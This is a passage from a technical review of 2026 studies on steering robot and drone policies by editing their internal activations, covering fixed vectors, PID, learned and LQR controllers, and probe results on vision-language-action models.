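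The tests of OpenVLA used ten long tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, with 10 or 20 neurons and α between 2 and 20. Editing the "fast" neurons produced movements 27.7% larger on average than editing the "slow" ones. Effect sizes ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so the difference was not in the expected direction in every setting. Editing "up" neurons in only the late layers worked almost as well as editing them in all layers, while editing only the early layers had very little effect. These results measure how far the arm moved, not whether it completed the task.

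The effects were smaller in a navigation model. Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, activated neurons for "forward" and suppressed those for "turn". Forward moves rose by 3.2%, while left turns fell by 19.3% and right turns by 0.8%. The test covered only five episodes.

They had more success with a difference vector that an operator switched on when needed. Their second model, AwareVLN, sometimes reasons in words before it acts. It did so in 12% of decisions with its usual camera but in only 3% with a low-mounted fisheye camera. Adding the vector raised the fisheye rate to 20% at α = 0.5, 55% at 1, 90% at 2 and 100% at 4. With a random vector, the rate never exceeded 3%.

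On a real robot, the operator waited until the unedited model had failed and then added the vector with α = 3. The robot recovered from 59.3% of its failures, which raised the success rate from 37.2% to 74.4%. Makowski and colleagues did not compare this with a second attempt without the vector, so some of the recoveries may not be due to the edit. They suggest controlling α automatically as a next step.

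### Replacing the fixed value with a controller

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tried automatic control on neurons chosen in much the same way. They selected ten motion-related neurons in OpenVLA and updated their values at every step. The first version uses a PID controller, a standard tool in engineering:

αₜ = 4eₜ + 0.5 Σe + 1(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

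The first two terms respond to the current error and the accumulated error, as in the arm example. The third responds to how fast the error is changing and damps oscillations. A single value of α, kept between 0 and 20, applies to all ten neurons. The target was twice the gripper's initial height in one set of tests and a speed of 30 cm/s in another.

The second version replaces the formula with a small policy trained by PPO, which gives each neuron its own value. Its inputs are the ten activations, their change since the last step, its own previous output and the share of the episode that has passed. The reward is

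rₜ = r_steer + λr_task

where r_steer is the current height or speed, r_task rewards completing the task, and λ sets the balance between them. Height and speed enter only through the reward during training, so this controller reacts to activations rather than to the measured error. Babu and colleagues trained a separate one for every task, starting from the PID controller's output. Without that start, success fell from 75% to 65%.

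They compared both versions with the unedited model and with the fixed values of Häon and colleagues. The table averages the results over four groups of LIBERO tasks.

| Neuron values | Success, height tests | Mean height | Success, speed tests | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 71.4% | 0.79 m | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed at 5 | 70.8% | 0.79 m | 71.6% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3% | 0.79 m | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
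| Fixed at 20 | 27.4% | 0.76 m | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 0.79 m | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.9% | 0.79 m | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

Babu and colleagues conclude that feedback gives a better trade-off between steering and task success. On these tasks, though, the controllers kept success high but hardly steered the robot, whose speed stayed at about half the target. Because mean speed includes pauses for grasping, the researchers also measured how far speed exceeded 20 cm/s during fast movements. This excess averaged 3.0 cm/s both with the PID controller and without any edit. Fixing neurons at 20 raised it to 4.2 cm/s, but the robot then almost never completed its task.

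The PID controller may have had a weak effect because of the units of its error. At a speed of 14 cm/s, the error is 16 cm/s. Multiplying this by 4 gives 64, far above the limit of 20, so the controller would have behaved like a fixed value of 20, which it evidently did not. If the error is in metres per second, the same term is only 0.64, much smaller than any fixed value in the comparison.

The learned controller's higher success rate may have little to do with steering either. The controller is rewarded partly for success, so it can learn any change to the ten neurons that helps the robot finish the task, whether or not that change makes the arm move higher or faster.

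A test on pick-and-place tasks from another dataset, BridgeData V2, supports the method better. The unedited model moved at 16.9 cm/s and succeeded in 40% of trials. Fixing the neurons at 20 raised the speed to 25.2 cm/s but cut success to 14.9%. The PID controller reached 18.9 cm/s with 45.8% success, and the learned controller reached 21.4 cm/s with 48.9%. Both controllers achieved part of the requested speed increase without the usual drop in success.

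With a different model, X-VLA, the measure of steering becomes unreliable. Babu and colleagues sum the gripper's height above a threshold over the whole episode. Fixing neurons at 20 raised this total from 162 to 627, although the mean and 95th-percentile heights fell. A robot that fails and keeps moving until time runs out can accumulate a large total without lifting its arm higher. The learned controller's total of 400 has the same weakness, since its mean height was also slightly below the unedited model's. Its success rate was 60%, compared with 59% without an edit and 25% with the fixed value.

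### Feedback from one layer to the next

*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (Hong, Skifstad and colleagues, 2026) presents WA-LQR, which applies optimal control to the activations of world action models. These models predict future camera images as well as robot movements, and developers build them by adapting video generators to robot data. The aim was to keep the robot working when the camera angle changed, the gripper started in an unusual position or noise corrupted the image.

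Their fixed-vector baseline is an ordinary difference vector between matching normal and disturbed inputs. WA-LQR first projects the activations onto the few directions in which these inputs differ most. If z is the projected activation, v the unit vector from disturbed to normal, and β the desired reading along v, the shortfall and the edit are

e = β − v·z and u = Kev

The matrix K comes from the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method for steering a system at minimum cost. It treats the network's layers as if they were successive moments in time, approximates each layer by a matrix, and chooses the edits that minimise

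Σ (δzᵀQδz + δuᵀRδu)

Here δz is the distance from the target and δu is the edit. Q sets the penalty for missing the target, and R sets the penalty for large edits. If a single activation is 2 below its target and the layer passes an edit of size u on unchanged, then with Q = 1 the total penalty is (2 − u)² + Ru², which is lowest at u = 2/(1 + R). The edit is 1 when R = 1 and 0.2 when R = 9. If the activation is already at its target, the edit is zero, whereas adding a fixed vector would still change it.

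The feedback therefore runs from layer to layer while the network computes its next movements, not from one step of the episode to the next. New observations affect the edit only through the activations. R grows on a preset schedule over the episode, so the steering is strongest at the start and fades regardless of what the robot is doing.

The method requires each layer to be nearly linear for small changes. Hong and colleagues checked this by comparing the matrix's prediction with the layer's actual response to random changes, and found that the two agreed closely in direction and size. The matrices were also similar enough across inputs to reuse on other tasks. At least in the directions tested, the individual layers showed little sign of the abrupt changes in slope that can make a fixed vector fail.

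The tests covered three models on LIBERO tasks, with 30 trials per task for the main one, Cosmos-Policy. Steering raised success rates by up to 41%. WA-LQR worked best against changes in camera angle and gripper position, but the fixed vector did better against image noise. In a second model, DiT4DiT, WA-LQR did best against both noise and gripper changes, while the fixed vector helped only with noise. Another baseline, which split the written instruction into subtasks, either made no difference or made performance worse.

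Neither method helped much in the third model, LingBot-VA. The fixed vector often reduced task success by steering too strongly, a problem WA-LQR avoided. Hong and colleagues had predicted the poor result because a linear classifier could barely separate normal from disturbed activations in this model. Across models and tasks, gains tended to be larger where the two kinds of activations were easier to separate. The researchers chose groups of tasks whose activations had similar structure, so the gains may not extend to arbitrary tasks.

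### Information that does not reach the action

A controller that corrects a signal read from the activations helps only if that signal also governs the robot's behaviour. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found a case where the signal did not govern behaviour. In simulated scenes with six objects, they changed the instruction to name a different visible, reachable object. The VLA model π0.5 targeted the newly named object in 13.0% of trials and the original one in 86.5%. Three other models, including LingBot-VA, targeted the new object in less than 2% of trials. The preference for the original object also appeared on real robots.

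Linear probes nevertheless identified the newly named object with essentially perfect accuracy in both models probed. A controller that tracked such a probe would detect no error to correct while the robot reached for the wrong object.

The probes had an easy task because they read activations for the instruction's words, which include the object's name. The name may not have reached the layers that choose a movement. By an attention-based measure, the instruction supplied 26–28% of what π0.5's action layers drew on in LIBERO, and about 10% on the real robot. Jiang and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause of the failure.

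The models do use language when the scene alone doesn't show which task to perform. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success from 98.2% to 64.9% in tasks where the scene largely reveals the target, and from 98.0% to 11.7% in tasks with several possible goals in the same scene.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, intervened directly in the action layers. They recorded activations during one task and copied them into two late layers at every step of another task in a different scene. π0.5 then followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The rates for two other VLA models were 57.0% (GR00T N1.5) and 52.1% (SmolVLA).

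This edit controls π0.5's movements almost completely, but it suppresses the policy's response to the scene. In tests on a physical arm, Grant and colleagues moved the object 10–15 cm after making the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and closed its gripper there, whether or not anything was in that spot. This result follows partly from the edit itself, because overwriting activations so close to the output leaves the current camera image little influence.

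### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Apart from the agents in Policy Dissection, the policies in these experiments learned mainly from recorded robot data rather than from reward. The feedback calculation applies to any policy, but the method of choosing neurons relies on a vocabulary left over from language training, which a maze or Sokoban policy lacks. Li and colleagues' frequency matching needs only recordings of behaviour, so it is easier to transfer. Edits may also reduce task success by different amounts in the two kinds of policy. A policy that has only imitated good demonstrations may recover badly when an edit takes it somewhere unfamiliar, while an agent that learned by trial and error has trained on more of its own mistakes. No one appears to have compared the two.

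The gap between instruction and action probably also exists in the maze policy. Jiang and colleagues note that robot datasets often pair each scene with a single task, so a model can learn to ignore the instruction. The maze policy similarly learned to go to a familiar place, though it was trained by reward.

The closest recent test on a policy trained by reinforcement learning is *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* by Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026). Their frozen policy flies small drones to their goals around obstacles. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one of its layers and picked the latents that correlated most reliably with the behaviour they wanted to change. A second policy, trained with PPO, then edits each chosen latent ℓ at every step:

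ℓ′ = mℓ + c

For given values of m and c, this is a scaling and a shift. But the second policy recomputes m and c at each step from the latents, its previous edit and information about the task, so the edit can depend non-linearly on the state. The reward favours the requested behaviour and penalises crashes. Das and colleagues report that the drones could follow a set speed profile, hold a square formation and reduce their exposure to surveillance cameras while still flying to their goals.

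The original policy had never encountered cameras and has no input for them. The second policy receives their positions and computes edits from them. The experiment therefore shows that the frozen layers can produce a flight path that avoids cameras, but the avoidance comes from the second policy, much as the link between colour and direction in the corridor came from the edit.
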